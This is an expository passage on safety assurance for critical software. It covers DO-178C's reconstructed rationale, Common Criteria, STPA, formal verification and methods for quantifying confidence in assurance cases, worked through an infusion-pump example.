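From 2005 to 2011, a joint committee of RTCA, an American aviation standards body, and its European counterpart worked on DO-178C, which updated the 1992 standard DO-178B without rewriting it. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway, 2015), complying with DO-178B had been the main way to get airliner software approved for about two decades.

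Before developers apply DO-178C, engineers assess the safety of the aircraft and give each piece of software a level based on the worst effect it could have. Level A is for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure, and its developer must meet 71 objectives. Level D is for software whose worst effect is minor, and it has 26 objectives. Level E has none. One objective is that the software's requirements are accurate and consistent. The standard also suggests activities for meeting the objectives, but a developer may propose others if the regulator agrees.

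Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements, which DO-178C doesn't cover. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit this pattern because the flight-control software worked as Boeing had designed it, repeatedly pushing the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

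This record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the objectives contributed to it. Airlines also benefit from trained pilots, accident investigation and the separate safety assessment. Rushby considers current practice undeniably effective but adds that nobody really knows why. This matters when a developer wants to replace a required test with a new kind of analysis. DO-178C allows alternative methods if the developer explains why they will satisfy the objectives. But the committee published no such explanation for its own methods, so the developer has nothing to compare the new explanation with.

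### The argument that the committee left out

Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon, both of NASA, reconstructed the missing argument for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, kept to the wording of the standard and its supporting documents and speculated as little as possible. They started at Level D and added what each higher level required. In simplified form, their Level D argument runs:

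- The software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for Level D.
  - The high-level requirements for the software properly reflect what the aircraft's designers need from it.
    - They comply with the system requirements.
    - They are accurate and consistent.
    - Engineers can trace each one back to the system requirements.
  - The finished code satisfies the high-level requirements.

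A second argument supports confidence in the evidence. It covers planning, checks on the verification results, version control, quality assurance and liaison with the regulator. Moving from Level B to Level A adds only to this argument, for example by requiring someone other than the developer to confirm more of the results.

The argument infers a top claim about safety from claims about correctness. Holloway and Graydon accept this step only because a separate safety process has to determine which requirements would make the aircraft safe. Without that process, a developer could follow the standard and correctly implement a dangerous requirement. For example, the invented pump's rate software has to run the motor at the rate the nurse enters. If she types 50 instead of 5.0 and the drug library's limit doesn't stop her, correct software will deliver ten times the intended dose.

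The software's level also comes from outside the standard. Suppose the pump's maker had treated the rate software as Level D because the limiter would stop a racing motor. That reason would no longer have held once the hospital added the strong painkiller, which is infused at rates well below the limiter's ceiling. The software would then have needed a higher level, even though the maker could still show that it met all 26 Level D objectives.

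Holloway and Graydon often could not find a reason why a group of objectives was sufficient. At Level D, for example, the high-level requirements must meet the three conditions listed above. At Level C they must also be verifiable, conform to the developer's standards and contain accurate algorithms. Neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why a developer may omit these checks at Level D. In the reconstructed argument, Holloway and Graydon could therefore write only that the Level D conditions are sufficient for Level D.

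The committee had tried to write a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they disagreed about why, and even more about which objectives belonged at which level. Holloway and Graydon suggest that the missing reasons may help explain why, according to applicants, different assessors demand different things. Assessors who know a rule's purpose can apply it consistently to cases its writers did not foresee.

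The reconstruction doesn't prove that DO-178C is sound. Holloway and Graydon thought the main arguments seemed generally adequate, but that they could not judge the supporting ones without an actual product. They saw this as support for the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. They also acknowledged that others might reconstruct the argument differently.

In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared how a developer could justify the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes with an assurance case and under a prescriptive standard. They concluded that the approaches complement each other, and that developers who follow a standard still need an argument to explain how their evidence supports safety. The comparison was a worked example that did not measure cost or faults found, and all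 four researchers were at York, where GSN began.

### Checklists, audits and Common Criteria

A hospital could use a one-page checklist that requires each pump to have a hardware limiter, signed updates and a password for technicians. An auditor could complete it in an afternoon, and two auditors would probably agree. But the checklist would pass the original pump, as would a rule that every pump must have a limiter. NIST uses the term "veneer security" for security features without assurance that they work, and classes compliance as a form of it. It accepts that compliance can inform a judgement, but not as the only basis for one. In an assurance case, a completed checklist can support a narrow claim such as "every pump on the wards has a limiter".

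Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, goes further because somebody examines the product. The maker writes a "security target", which lists what the product protects, the threats it should resist, its security functions and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate. The seven evaluation assurance levels run from functional testing to a formally verified design. At a higher level, the laboratory examines the product more thoroughly, but the product doesn't necessarily resist more attacks.

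If the pump's maker assumes in the security target that nobody hostile can reach the ward network, the laboratory may never test an attack from a reception computer. The certificate would be accurate, but the hospital could not rely on it unless its own network met that assumption. The certificate also covers only a particular version and configuration, so an urgent repair to the signature checker would leave the hospital running software that the laboratory had not examined.

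An assurance case can deal with both problems openly. The laboratory's report becomes a solution under G14, the claim that the pump rejects unsigned updates and libraries. The maker needs further goals, for example that the wards run the evaluated version and that the hospital's network matches the evaluation's assumptions. If the hospital cannot support these goals, it will know where the certificate stops being useful.

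### Risk figures, STPA and formal verification

Quantitative risk assessment combines fault trees, event trees and failure data into figures such as the pump's 1.1 overdoses per million infusions, which the maker used as evidence for G9. Like the trees, it misses any cause the analyst did not model.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method of Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. It treats accidents as a problem of control, and can therefore find dangers in systems where every part works as designed. The analyst follows four steps:

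1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the pump, the loss is injury to a patient, and the hazards include overdose and underdose.
2. Draw who or what controls each part and what information comes back. The nurse sets the rate, the rate software drives the motor, and the limiter can cut the motor's power when its sensor shows excess flow.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too early or too late.
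4. Work out how each dangerous case could arise.

The action "the limiter cuts the power" is dangerous to omit during excess flow, so the analyst asks what could cause the omission. The limiter needs a working sensor, the sensor needs power, and in the original pump that power came from the supply that could make the motor race. The analyst can find this fault without knowing how often it happens.

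The action "the nurse changes the rate" is dangerous when it comes too late. The five-minute keypad lockout can cause this delay even if the nurse, the keypad and the software all behave as the designers expected. A fault tree for overdose would not include this delay.

STPA doesn't estimate how often harm occurs, so the maker cannot use it to show that harmful overdoses stay below one in a million. It also depends on the diagram, so an analyst who leaves out the pharmacists will not examine their mistakes. Its results still fit well into an assurance case. They give the maker better grounds for assuming that its hazard list is complete, and the new requirements, such as a time limit for changing the rate, can become goals in the case.

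Formal verification addresses a weakness of testing, which can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. A program with just two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion input combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 580,000 years. A mathematical proof can cover every combination at once. The pump's maker could try to prove that the rate software never commands the motor to exceed the entered rate. NIST notes that cost and complexity usually restrict such methods to projects that need the highest assurance. Developers can use them to prove that a security policy is complete within its scope and doesn't contradict itself, and then to check the design and implementation against it.

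A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification or the proof's assumptions may be wrong. A proof about the pump's software would normally assume that the processor executes instructions correctly, which may not be true when the supply voltage is faulty. It also would not prevent the tenfold typing error, because the motor would be running at the rate the nurse entered.

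A developer can combine a proof with tests. *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) discusses an argument in which both support the same claim of correctness. The tests run the real system, so they can reveal hardware problems that the proof excludes by assumption. But engineers normally judge the test results against the same specification that the proof uses. If that specification is wrong, both kinds of evidence can mislead. An author who treats the tests and the proof as completely independent will therefore overestimate the strength of the case.

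### The pump under three methods

Suppose the maker applies three of these methods to an early version of the pump, which still has the shared power supply and also the PIN for nurses. This version has five weaknesses. The table assumes competent engineers and a security target that covers attacks over the ward network.

| Weakness | Software standard like DO-178C | Common Criteria | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
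| A coding error sometimes makes the motor run too fast | Probably caught by tests against the requirements | Missed, unless the error affects a security function | Missed, because the analyst does not inspect the code |
| The limiter and the rate software share a power supply | Missed, because the objectives concern software | Missed, because no attacker is involved | Caught |
| The pump accepts some forged drug libraries | Missed, if no requirement mentions forgery | Probably caught by testers who try forgeries | Partly: the analyst sees the danger but does not test the checker |
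| The PIN lockout delays an urgent change of rate | Missed, because the software meets its requirement | Missed, because the lockout is a security function | Caught |
| The limiter fails in 1 of every 100 cases, not 1 in 1,000 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A maker that used only the software standard would probably correct the coding error and sell the pump with the other four weaknesses. If it used only STPA, it would find the shared supply and the lockout but could miss the coding error. All three methods together would still miss the limiter's high failure rate, which would raise the number of overdoses caused by the software and limiter failing together from 1 to 10 per million infusions. The maker needs bench tests and a fault tree to find this rate.

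The table has no column for the assurance case because drawing a diagram would not uncover any of these weaknesses. An assurance case helps the maker see which claims the other methods have left unsupported. If the maker had put the results of all three methods into its GSN argument, the goal for the limiter's failure rate would have had no solution beneath it. The gap is visible only if somebody has written that goal, and a maker that starts from its existing reports may not write it.

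### When to prescribe and when to argue

Winstead (2025), in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*, prefers a prescriptive approach wherever it is adequate, because a checklist gives people more confidence that approval will come on time. Like Bishop and colleagues, he thinks it suits established technology, and he adds that the design should be simple and predictable and the consequences of failure limited. New technology, complicated designs and severe consequences call for an argument. A developer can also mix the two. The pump's maker could follow fixed rules for the battery and electrical insulation and write an argument for the networked drug library.

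Steam boilers show what rules and inspection can achieve once engineers understand a technology. According to an 1899 British assessment cited by Rushby, boiler explosions fell from 561 in 1866–1875 to 317 in 1886–1895, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, although pressures had risen and there were presumably more boilers. The assessment credited better design, operation and technology, such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. This before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law. Still, drilled holes suit a rule well, because an inspector can check them and the reason for them is much the same for every boiler.

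Rules of this kind usually follow accidents. In 1862 a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in England, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. This was a sensible response to a known danger, but Rushby points out that rules based on past accidents do not anticipate new kinds of failure. For example, nobody could have written a useful rule about the pump's network connection before pumps had one.

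An assurance case can be written for a system with no precedent, but each one needs expert reviewers. An inspector needs little expertise to count a mine's shafts, while a reviewer of the pump's case has to understand power supplies, nursing and network attacks. Winstead cites a 2017 study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who examined case studies and interviewed experts. His summary on whether assurance cases offer a more efficient route to certification is "Maybe, once an organization has experience".

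Rushby's main worry is that assurance cases have too few reviewers. Many specialists examine an industry standard before publication, and many more use it afterwards, whereas perhaps only the developer and the regulator will ever read a case written for one product. As a compromise, he recommends that an industry write its standards as templates for assurance cases, much like GSN patterns. Developers would adapt a template that many experts had already criticised, and reviewers could concentrate on the changes.

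### NASA, the FAA and the Overarching Properties

When Holloway and Graydon published their reconstruction in 2018, the FAA was working on a small set of "overarching properties" that could replace the long lists of objectives used for approval. The reconstruction had contributed to the first draft of these properties. Researchers were using assurance cases to explore how a regulator could judge whether a product had them. If the work succeeded, it would become the basis of an optional alternative to DO-178C.

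Winstead sets out the properties in a version adapted for security:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the people entitled to use the system want.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system beyond the specified behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

He adds a fourth property, that developers can change the system and keep the same level of assurance. The pump's typing error is a problem of intent, because the specification lets the software act on the typing mistake. Innocuity would cover an old factory password that the maker forgot to remove. No requirement mentions the password, so the system could pass every test against its requirements while the password still worked.

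The change is gradual. In 2025 Winstead recommended the properties for security claims and described a movement to change traditional practice. He cited a 2021 industrial case study on using them to show compliance. NASA already has a handbook for its own systems that is organised around claims. According to NIST's summary, the top claim is that the system is adequately safe, and the claims below it are that its design, construction and operation are as safe as is reasonably practicable.

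A regulator that replaces 71 objectives with three properties has fewer items to check but must make harder judgements. For the pump, an assessor would have to decide whether the evidence for intent covers nurses who mistype, pharmacists who add stronger drugs and patients who need an urgent change of rate.

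## Measuring confidence in an argument, from the 2000s

An assessor who has read the pump's whole argument and found no gap still has to decide how sure to be that G1, the top claim, is true. Most assessors express their confidence in words such as "high confidence", but researchers have also tried to calculate it from the graph.

Both words and numbers have misled people about risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on calculated risk figures while engineers worried about the rubber seals in cold weather.

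Confidence in a claim about the pumps is separate from any frequency stated in the claim. G4 sets a limit on how often equipment failures in the pumps cause a harmful overdose. Confidence in G4 is the probability, in the assessor's judgement, that the pumps meet this limit. It falls when she doubts that the fault tree is complete, even if the limit stays the same.

One reason to quantify confidence is the cost of gathering evidence. The aviation standard DO-178C requires less evidence for less critical software, but nobody can say how much confidence is lost by omitting each check.

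### Bayesian networks and belief functions

In a Bayesian network, each node is an uncertain statement, and an arrow shows that the probability of one statement depends on another. When someone enters a new result, software updates the whole network using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence.

Suppose the pump's maker is 80 per cent sure, before any tests, that the limiter is good. There is a 10 per cent chance that the test bench's flow sensor is stuck, in which case every limiter appears to pass. Assume for simplicity that when the sensor works, good limiters always pass and bad ones always fail. The chance that the limiter is good and passes is 0.8, and the chance that it is bad and passes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the limiter passes, the maker's confidence should therefore rise to 0.8/0.82, or 97.6 per cent.

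The maker then repeats the test on the same bench, and the limiter passes again. If the two results were independent, the chance that the limiter is bad and passes both tests would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, and confidence would rise to 99.8 per cent. But a stuck sensor would pass a bad limiter both times, so confidence should stay at 97.6 per cent. A Bayesian network gives the correct figure if both test results have an arrow from the same sensor node. GSN has no links between items of evidence, so the network has to be drawn separately.

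An assessor who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 must give its denial 0.3, even if she has no evidence against the claim. With the belief functions of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, she can assign part of the total to neither the claim nor its denial.

Ayoub and colleagues used this in a 2013 proposal, with an example that has two items of evidence for the claim that a hazard is rare enough. They scored the fault tree 0.7 for the claim, 0.1 against and 0.2 undecided, and the test results 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies each score from one item by each score from the other:

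- **For:** 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66
- **Against:** 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09
- **Undecided:** 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- **Contradictory:** 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19

The rule discards the contradictory 0.19 and divides the rest by 0.81, which gives 0.815 for, 0.111 against and 0.074 undecided. Confidence in the claim therefore lies between 0.815 and 0.889, depending on how the undecided part turns out. The rule assumes that the two items are independent, so applying it to the two bench tests would repeat the maker's mistake of counting them separately.

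### How NASA tested the proposals

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, collected twelve proposed techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or closely related methods, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their method with an example that gave a believable result.

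Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example. They then changed the system or the evidence but kept the proposal's rules and, where possible, its weights, so that its supporters could not easily object that they had misused the method. The table shows four of the results.

| What they changed | Calculated confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|
| The proof that one of 21 hazards has been eliminated turns out to be worthless | Falls from 0.801 to 0.765 |
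| Service records show that one of the 21 hazards happens far too often | Falls from 0.801 to 0.777 |
| Confidence that the hazard list is complete drops from 85 per cent to 0.1 per cent | Falls from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent |
| The system has 20 hazards, and the assessor has high confidence or better that each is under control | "Very low confidence" |

The first two rows come from Ayoub and colleagues' method, which averages the scores for separate hazards, so twenty good scores hide a bad one. The method in the last row has the opposite fault. It multiplies the scores, so small doubts about each hazard combine into a large doubt about the system.

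Another proposal used a questionnaire to judge how far to trust a hazard log. It asked whether the person who checked the log was independent, whether records showed who had attended the hazard workshops, and whether there was information on people's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence who worked separately and attended every workshop. Their log would score very well, because the questionnaire counted any information on competence, even a record of incompetence.

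Graydon and Holloway also tested whether the score depends on how an author divides up the hazards. They merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that confidence fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing the scores of the three remaining hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives about 0.56. A change in wording therefore still lowers the score by about a quarter, which is a real flaw, but it wouldn't make the method reject the argument, contrary to their claim. The method informally rejects an argument when the undecided share is large, and here that share would be under 0.08.

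They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals. Two of the remaining three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for altering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, say that all twelve can produce implausible results, which goes further than the study did.

Only two of the proposals included a test on people. In one, 31 students judged short arguments, and the method's results differed from their judgements by roughly one step on a verbal scale. The researchers had used the same judgements to set the method's parameters, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the method works on other arguments. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts thought the method would make assessments more accurate, but they had watched a presentation and had no data on its accuracy.

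Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide which critical systems to put into service unless there is strong, direct evidence that their results are trustworthy. They did not claim that the underlying probability theory was wrong. Their counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would fail on ordinary arguments. To find that out, they suggested testing whether different assessors get similar results, whether equally good arguments for one system score alike, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. A method could pass the first test by always reporting "medium confidence", so it would have to pass the others too.

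### Counting the doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) argued in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* that confidence in a claim grows only as people identify reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and rule them out. Working at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, they called this principle eliminative induction, after an idea of Francis Bacon's.

A defeater can attack an argument in three places. The examples use G10, the claim that the pump's limiter stops the motor in at least 999 of every 1,000 cases of excess flow.

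| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for G10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Limiters on the wards have failed in 5 of 1,000 cases. |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The bench has a steadier power supply than the wards. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The bench's flow sensor was stuck. |

A rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. With the other two, the claim may still be true, but the maker can no longer rely on the bench tests to support it.

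If people have identified n defeaters and ruled out i of them, the confidence is "i out of n". Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with a program made of four blocks of code and the claim that no block contains an error so gross that it shows up every time the block runs. One test runs three of the blocks successfully, so confidence in the claim is 3/4. They insist that this means three defeaters have been ruled out and one remains, not that confidence is 75 per cent. For the same reason, they don't shorten 2/4 to 1/2.

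Under this approach, a test that rules out no defeater adds no confidence, however many times it succeeds. For example, more bench runs on a steady power supply would not reduce the doubt about the wards' supply.

The main objection is that the count gives every doubt equal weight. Suppose the maker lists four defeaters for the original pump, and the shared power supply accounts for 90 per cent of the total doubt. Ruling out the other three gives a score of 3/4 but removes only a tenth of the doubt, whereas ruling out the power supply alone removes nine-tenths but gives a score of 1/4. A careful search can also lower the score. A maker that has ruled out all eight known defeaters and then finds four more drops from 8/8 to 8/12, although it now knows more about its pump. A chief medical officer who compared suppliers by this score could therefore favour one that had stopped looking for defeaters.

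The list is more useful than the fraction because it shows her which doubts remain, and she can ask an engineer how serious each one is.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, one of Adelard's founders, and John Rushby include defeaters in the graph, but they judge the logic of an argument before they calculate anything. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, builds arguments from the CAE blocks and requires that true subclaims guarantee the parent claim in every step. If the subclaims only make the parent claim likely, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the author has either reasoned badly or left out a subclaim.

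The missing condition usually goes into a "side-claim", the counterpart of the side-warrant in a CAE block. For the step from the pump's hazards to G1, the side-claim would be that the list contains every credible hazard and that the argument covers them both singly and in combination. The maker must support this claim like any other or mark it as an assumption.

They also divide the use of evidence into two steps. The lower step states what somebody measured, for example that the limiter stopped the motor in 999 of 1,000 bench runs. The upper step states what the measurement is supposed to show, namely that the limiter will do as well on the wards. To judge the upper step, an assessor can ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure of this, due to the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, is

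log [ P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false) ].

Suppose the claim is that no shared fault can disable the limiter. If the tests use a steady power supply, the limiter would pass whether or not it shared that supply with the rate software. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the tests provide no evidence for the claim. If a limiter with its own supply passes low-voltage tests 98 per cent of the time and one with a shared supply passes 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 20, so a pass is strong evidence for the claim.

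Measurements can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In the Second World War, American analysts counted the bullet holes in bombers that had returned. They found 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the count covered only aircraft that had survived, so it showed where a bomber could take damage and still fly home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the parts with the fewest holes, such as the engines.

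Anyone who doubts a claim, a step or an item of evidence can attach a defeater to it in the graph. The author must then defeat it with further argument, change the case or the system, or accept the doubt as residual. To accept it, the author must show that the risk is negligible, given how many similar doubts there are. For example, software that scans a program for errors may leave some warnings for people to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby think ten such warnings might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

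The aim is "indefeasible" justification, which means a case so thorough that the people responsible are confident no credible new information would change the decision. This is a good standard for deciding when to stop work, but the people responsible cannot confirm that their case meets it. The pump's maker might have called its case indefeasible in good faith while the drug library was at version 7, and version 8 would still have falsified assumption A4.

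The software that supports the approach treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, so a step that a reviewer examined carefully looks the same as one that nobody read.

### Combining 0.95 and 0.90

Suppose the assessor accepts the logic of the pump's argument, is 95 per cent sure of G4 (equipment failures) and 90 per cent sure of G5 (typing errors), and wants to know how sure she can be that both are true. The answer depends on how the doubts overlap. Formulas named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet give the limits:

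- **At worst, 0.85.** The doubts never overlap, so they add up to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.
- **If the claims are independent, 0.855.** This is 0.95 × 0.90.
- **At best, 0.90.** Whenever G4 is false, G5 is false too, so only the larger doubt counts.

The range of possible confidence in a set of claims is narrow for two claims but widens as claims are added. With ten claims at 0.95 each, confidence that all ten are true is 0.50 at worst, 0.60 if they are independent and 0.95 at best. An assessor who is nearly sure of each claim may therefore have only about an even chance of being right about all ten, and she cannot work out the actual figure without knowing how the doubts are related.

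Bloomfield and Rushby used the worst-case and independent formulas in earlier work but no longer recommend them for general use, because the result for the top claim of a large argument was always very low and hardly depended on what the argument was. Their 2025 method starts instead from how the subclaims remove doubts about the parent claim. The table applies this method to the same two figures.

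| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Pump example | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives independent grounds for the same claim | Low-voltage tests and a circuit analysis of the limiter | Multiply the doubts: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Both remove the same doubts | Two test campaigns on one bench | Take the larger figure | 0.95 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk, here half | Equipment failures and typing errors | Weighted average | 0.925 |
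| One depends on the other | Staff notice a fault, then withdraw the pump in time | Multiply, with the later figure assuming success in the earlier step | 0.855 |

The second rule is a Fréchet limit, a cautious choice for an assessor who suspects that two kinds of evidence overlap but doesn't know how much. The method then multiplies the result by the confidence in the step's side-claim.

The weighted average is correct if each possible situation falls under only one subclaim, for example if the question is whether one particular infusion will go well and only one hazard can affect it. But G2, the claim that the risk from overdose is acceptable, requires both G4 and G5 to be true. Confidence in both cannot exceed 0.90, so a chief medical officer who took the average of 0.925 as her confidence in G2 would be too sure.

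### The reply to NASA's counterexamples

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that the counterexamples Graydon and Holloway found do not apply to their method. Their main reason is that they calculate nothing until reviewers have judged every claim true and every step sound. If the proof for one of 21 hazards turned out to be worthless, reviewers would reject the claim it supported, and the assessment would stop before anyone calculated the misleading average.

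This answers the example, but it relies on the reviewers rather than the number. The average also gives little warning of milder weaknesses. If 19 hazards score 0.95 and one scores 0.80, a score at which a reviewer might still accept the claim as true, the equal-weight average is 0.9425, compared with 0.95 if all 20 scored 0.95. Anyone looking for the weak claim should check the separate scores.

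Bloomfield and Rushby have a stronger reply to the hazard-list example. In the proposal that NASA examined, confidence in the completeness of the list had almost no effect on confidence in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side-claim, so confidence in the top claim is 89.9 per cent if completeness is almost certain and 76.5 per cent if it is 85 per cent certain. If completeness were only 0.1 per cent certain, confidence in the top claim would be practically zero, although reviewers should already have rejected the argument.

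The same multiplication gives the wrong answer elsewhere. In one of their examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and an independent analysis gives 90 per cent, for a combined 99.5 per cent. They then suppose that the assessor is only 90 per cent sure the two methods are independent, and multiply to get about 89.5 per cent. This is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, though doubts about independence don't make the tests any worse. If she allows a 10 per cent chance that the methods overlap completely, the answer should be about 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 99 per cent. Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim is right only when the whole step fails if the side-claim is false.

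They say the NASA example of dividing claims differently is contrived. With an equal-weight average, claims at 95 and 50 per cent give 72.5 per cent, and splitting the better claim into ten parts of 95 per cent each raises this to 90.9. They reply that ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. A simpler answer, using their own formula, is to let the ten parts share the weight of the original claim. The average then stays at 72.5 per cent, but the assessor has to justify the weights.

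The 2025 report supports the method with worked examples but not with the tests that Graydon and Holloway asked for. It gives a better account of how doubts combine than the earlier proposals did, but there is still no evidence that two assessors using the method would produce similar numbers.

### What the number tells the chief medical officer

Suppose the maker reports 95 per cent confidence in G4. This means that the maker's assessors think there is one chance in 20 that their claim about equipment failures is false. It doesn't mean that 5 per cent of patients will come to harm, or that 5 per cent of pumps are faulty. Whether 95 per cent is enough depends on how bad the consequences would be if the claim were false.

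Bloomfield and Rushby cite a formula from nuclear guidance that combines the two cases: multiply the risk if the argument is right by the confidence in it, multiply the risk if the argument is wrong by the remaining doubt, and add the results. If the argument is right, equipment failures cause 0.55 harmful overdoses per million infusions. Suppose that if it is wrong they cause 20. The overall figure is

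0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.52 per million,

which is above the hospital's limit of 1, and two-thirds of it comes from the small chance that the argument is wrong. The maker would need nearly 98 per cent confidence to bring the figure below the limit. If the worst plausible mistake were another fault like the shared power supply, at about 3 harmful overdoses per million, the overall figure would be 0.67, and 95 per cent would be enough.

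She can therefore do little with a percentage alone. Graydon and Holloway make a similar point about a method that reports 80 per cent confidence. Unless its users have agreed in advance how to base a decision on that figure, nobody knows whether it is ample, just enough or far too low. She needs to ask what would happen if the claim were false, and which doubts make up the remaining 5 per cent. Adding a second limiter, or limiting the pump to one ward at first, might reduce the harm from a wrong argument more cheaply than further analysis would reduce the doubt.

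She should also ask who chose the figures. Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities in their Bayesian example are "plucked from the air", and they value the exercise mainly for what people learn by varying the inputs. In a real case the maker may set the inputs, as it does in the test of gross disproportion.

### Confidence after the pump enters service

Testing alone cannot feasibly establish a very low failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is about 50 per cent. Testing to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years.

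An assurance case gives people a reason for confidence before the first test. If assessors are 95 per cent sure that a system contains no critical fault, then after n failure-free hours, another 10n are likely to follow. Operators can therefore come to rely on the system in stages. An airline needs assurance only for a few aircraft over the first months, and failure-free operation in those months then supports confidence in the next, longer period.

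The hospital could apply similar reasoning to unknown design faults in the pump. If assessors start 95 per cent sure that there is no such fault, and none appears in the first month's 20,000 infusions, the rule supports about 200,000 more, or ten months. If no fault appears in those either, the 220,000 infusions would support another 2.2 million, more than the pumps will ever give. The chief medical officer could therefore make her first acceptance valid for a month and renew it for longer periods. This works only if the initial 95 per cent is justified and later infusions resemble the earlier ones. For example, eleven months without a fault on ordinary drugs would be little evidence about the strong painkiller in version 8 of the library.

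Confidence can also fall quickly. Suppose the assessors are 95 per cent sure of G11, the claim that the rate software and other parts fail no more often than the fault tree supposes, and the only alternative they consider is that the software fails twice as often. On the maker's monitoring figures, a month with 30 or more software failures has about a 2 per cent chance if G11 is true and a 96 per cent chance under the alternative. After one such month, Bayes' theorem gives

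(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.96) = 0.28.

Confidence in G11 has dropped from 95 to 28 per cent. The argument for G7, the frequency of overdoses, needs G11 as well as the fault tree and the limiter, so it cannot support more than 28 per cent confidence, however good the other evidence is. Diemert's method for dynamic cases makes updates of this general kind. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers would stop calculating because they could no longer judge G11 true. The maker would then have to repair the argument while the hospital decided whether to keep using the pumps.

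## Experiments and surveys on whether the graphs help

Supporters of assurance graphs say that writing one is worth the money, and a chief medical officer paying for one might ask for evidence. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015), a report for NASA, presents twelve examples of assurance cases from a range of fields and reviews the methods for evaluating them. Their second report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), which Winstead cites, investigates whether the cases are effective.

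Habli and colleagues list seven claims identified in the 2017 report. These include the claims that assurance cases organise information better than conventional methods, are more comprehensive than those methods alone, improve the allocation of responsibility and offer an efficient route to certification. The evidence comes from literature that contains very little systematic research and from interviewees' accounts of their own work. One of the seven, that assurance cases are "successful where suitable", is almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can always say that assurance cases were unsuitable wherever they failed. None of the seven is a direct claim that systems with assurance cases hurt fewer people.

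### Four claims to test

Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, turned such claims into experimentally testable hypotheses of the form "this form of argument produces more of this kind of value for this person than that alternative". For the pump, one hypothesis might be "A GSN argument helps the hospital's engineers find more faults than the same argument in prose." Anyone using the template must name an alternative, which general praise for safety cases often leaves out.

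The benefits that people expect from the graphs come down to four claims.

| Claim | How somebody could test it on the pump | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Readers understand the risks better | Managers answer questions from a GSN diagram or from prose | Experiments on risk diagrams, not on assurance arguments |
| Reviewers find more faults | Engineers look for planted errors in either version | Experiments on finding hazards, and one company's account |
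| Developers design better | Two teams design a pump, and only one writes an argument as it works | Practitioners' opinions, and the same company's account |
| Systems do less harm | Hospitals compare overdoses on similar pumps with and without a case | No direct evidence |

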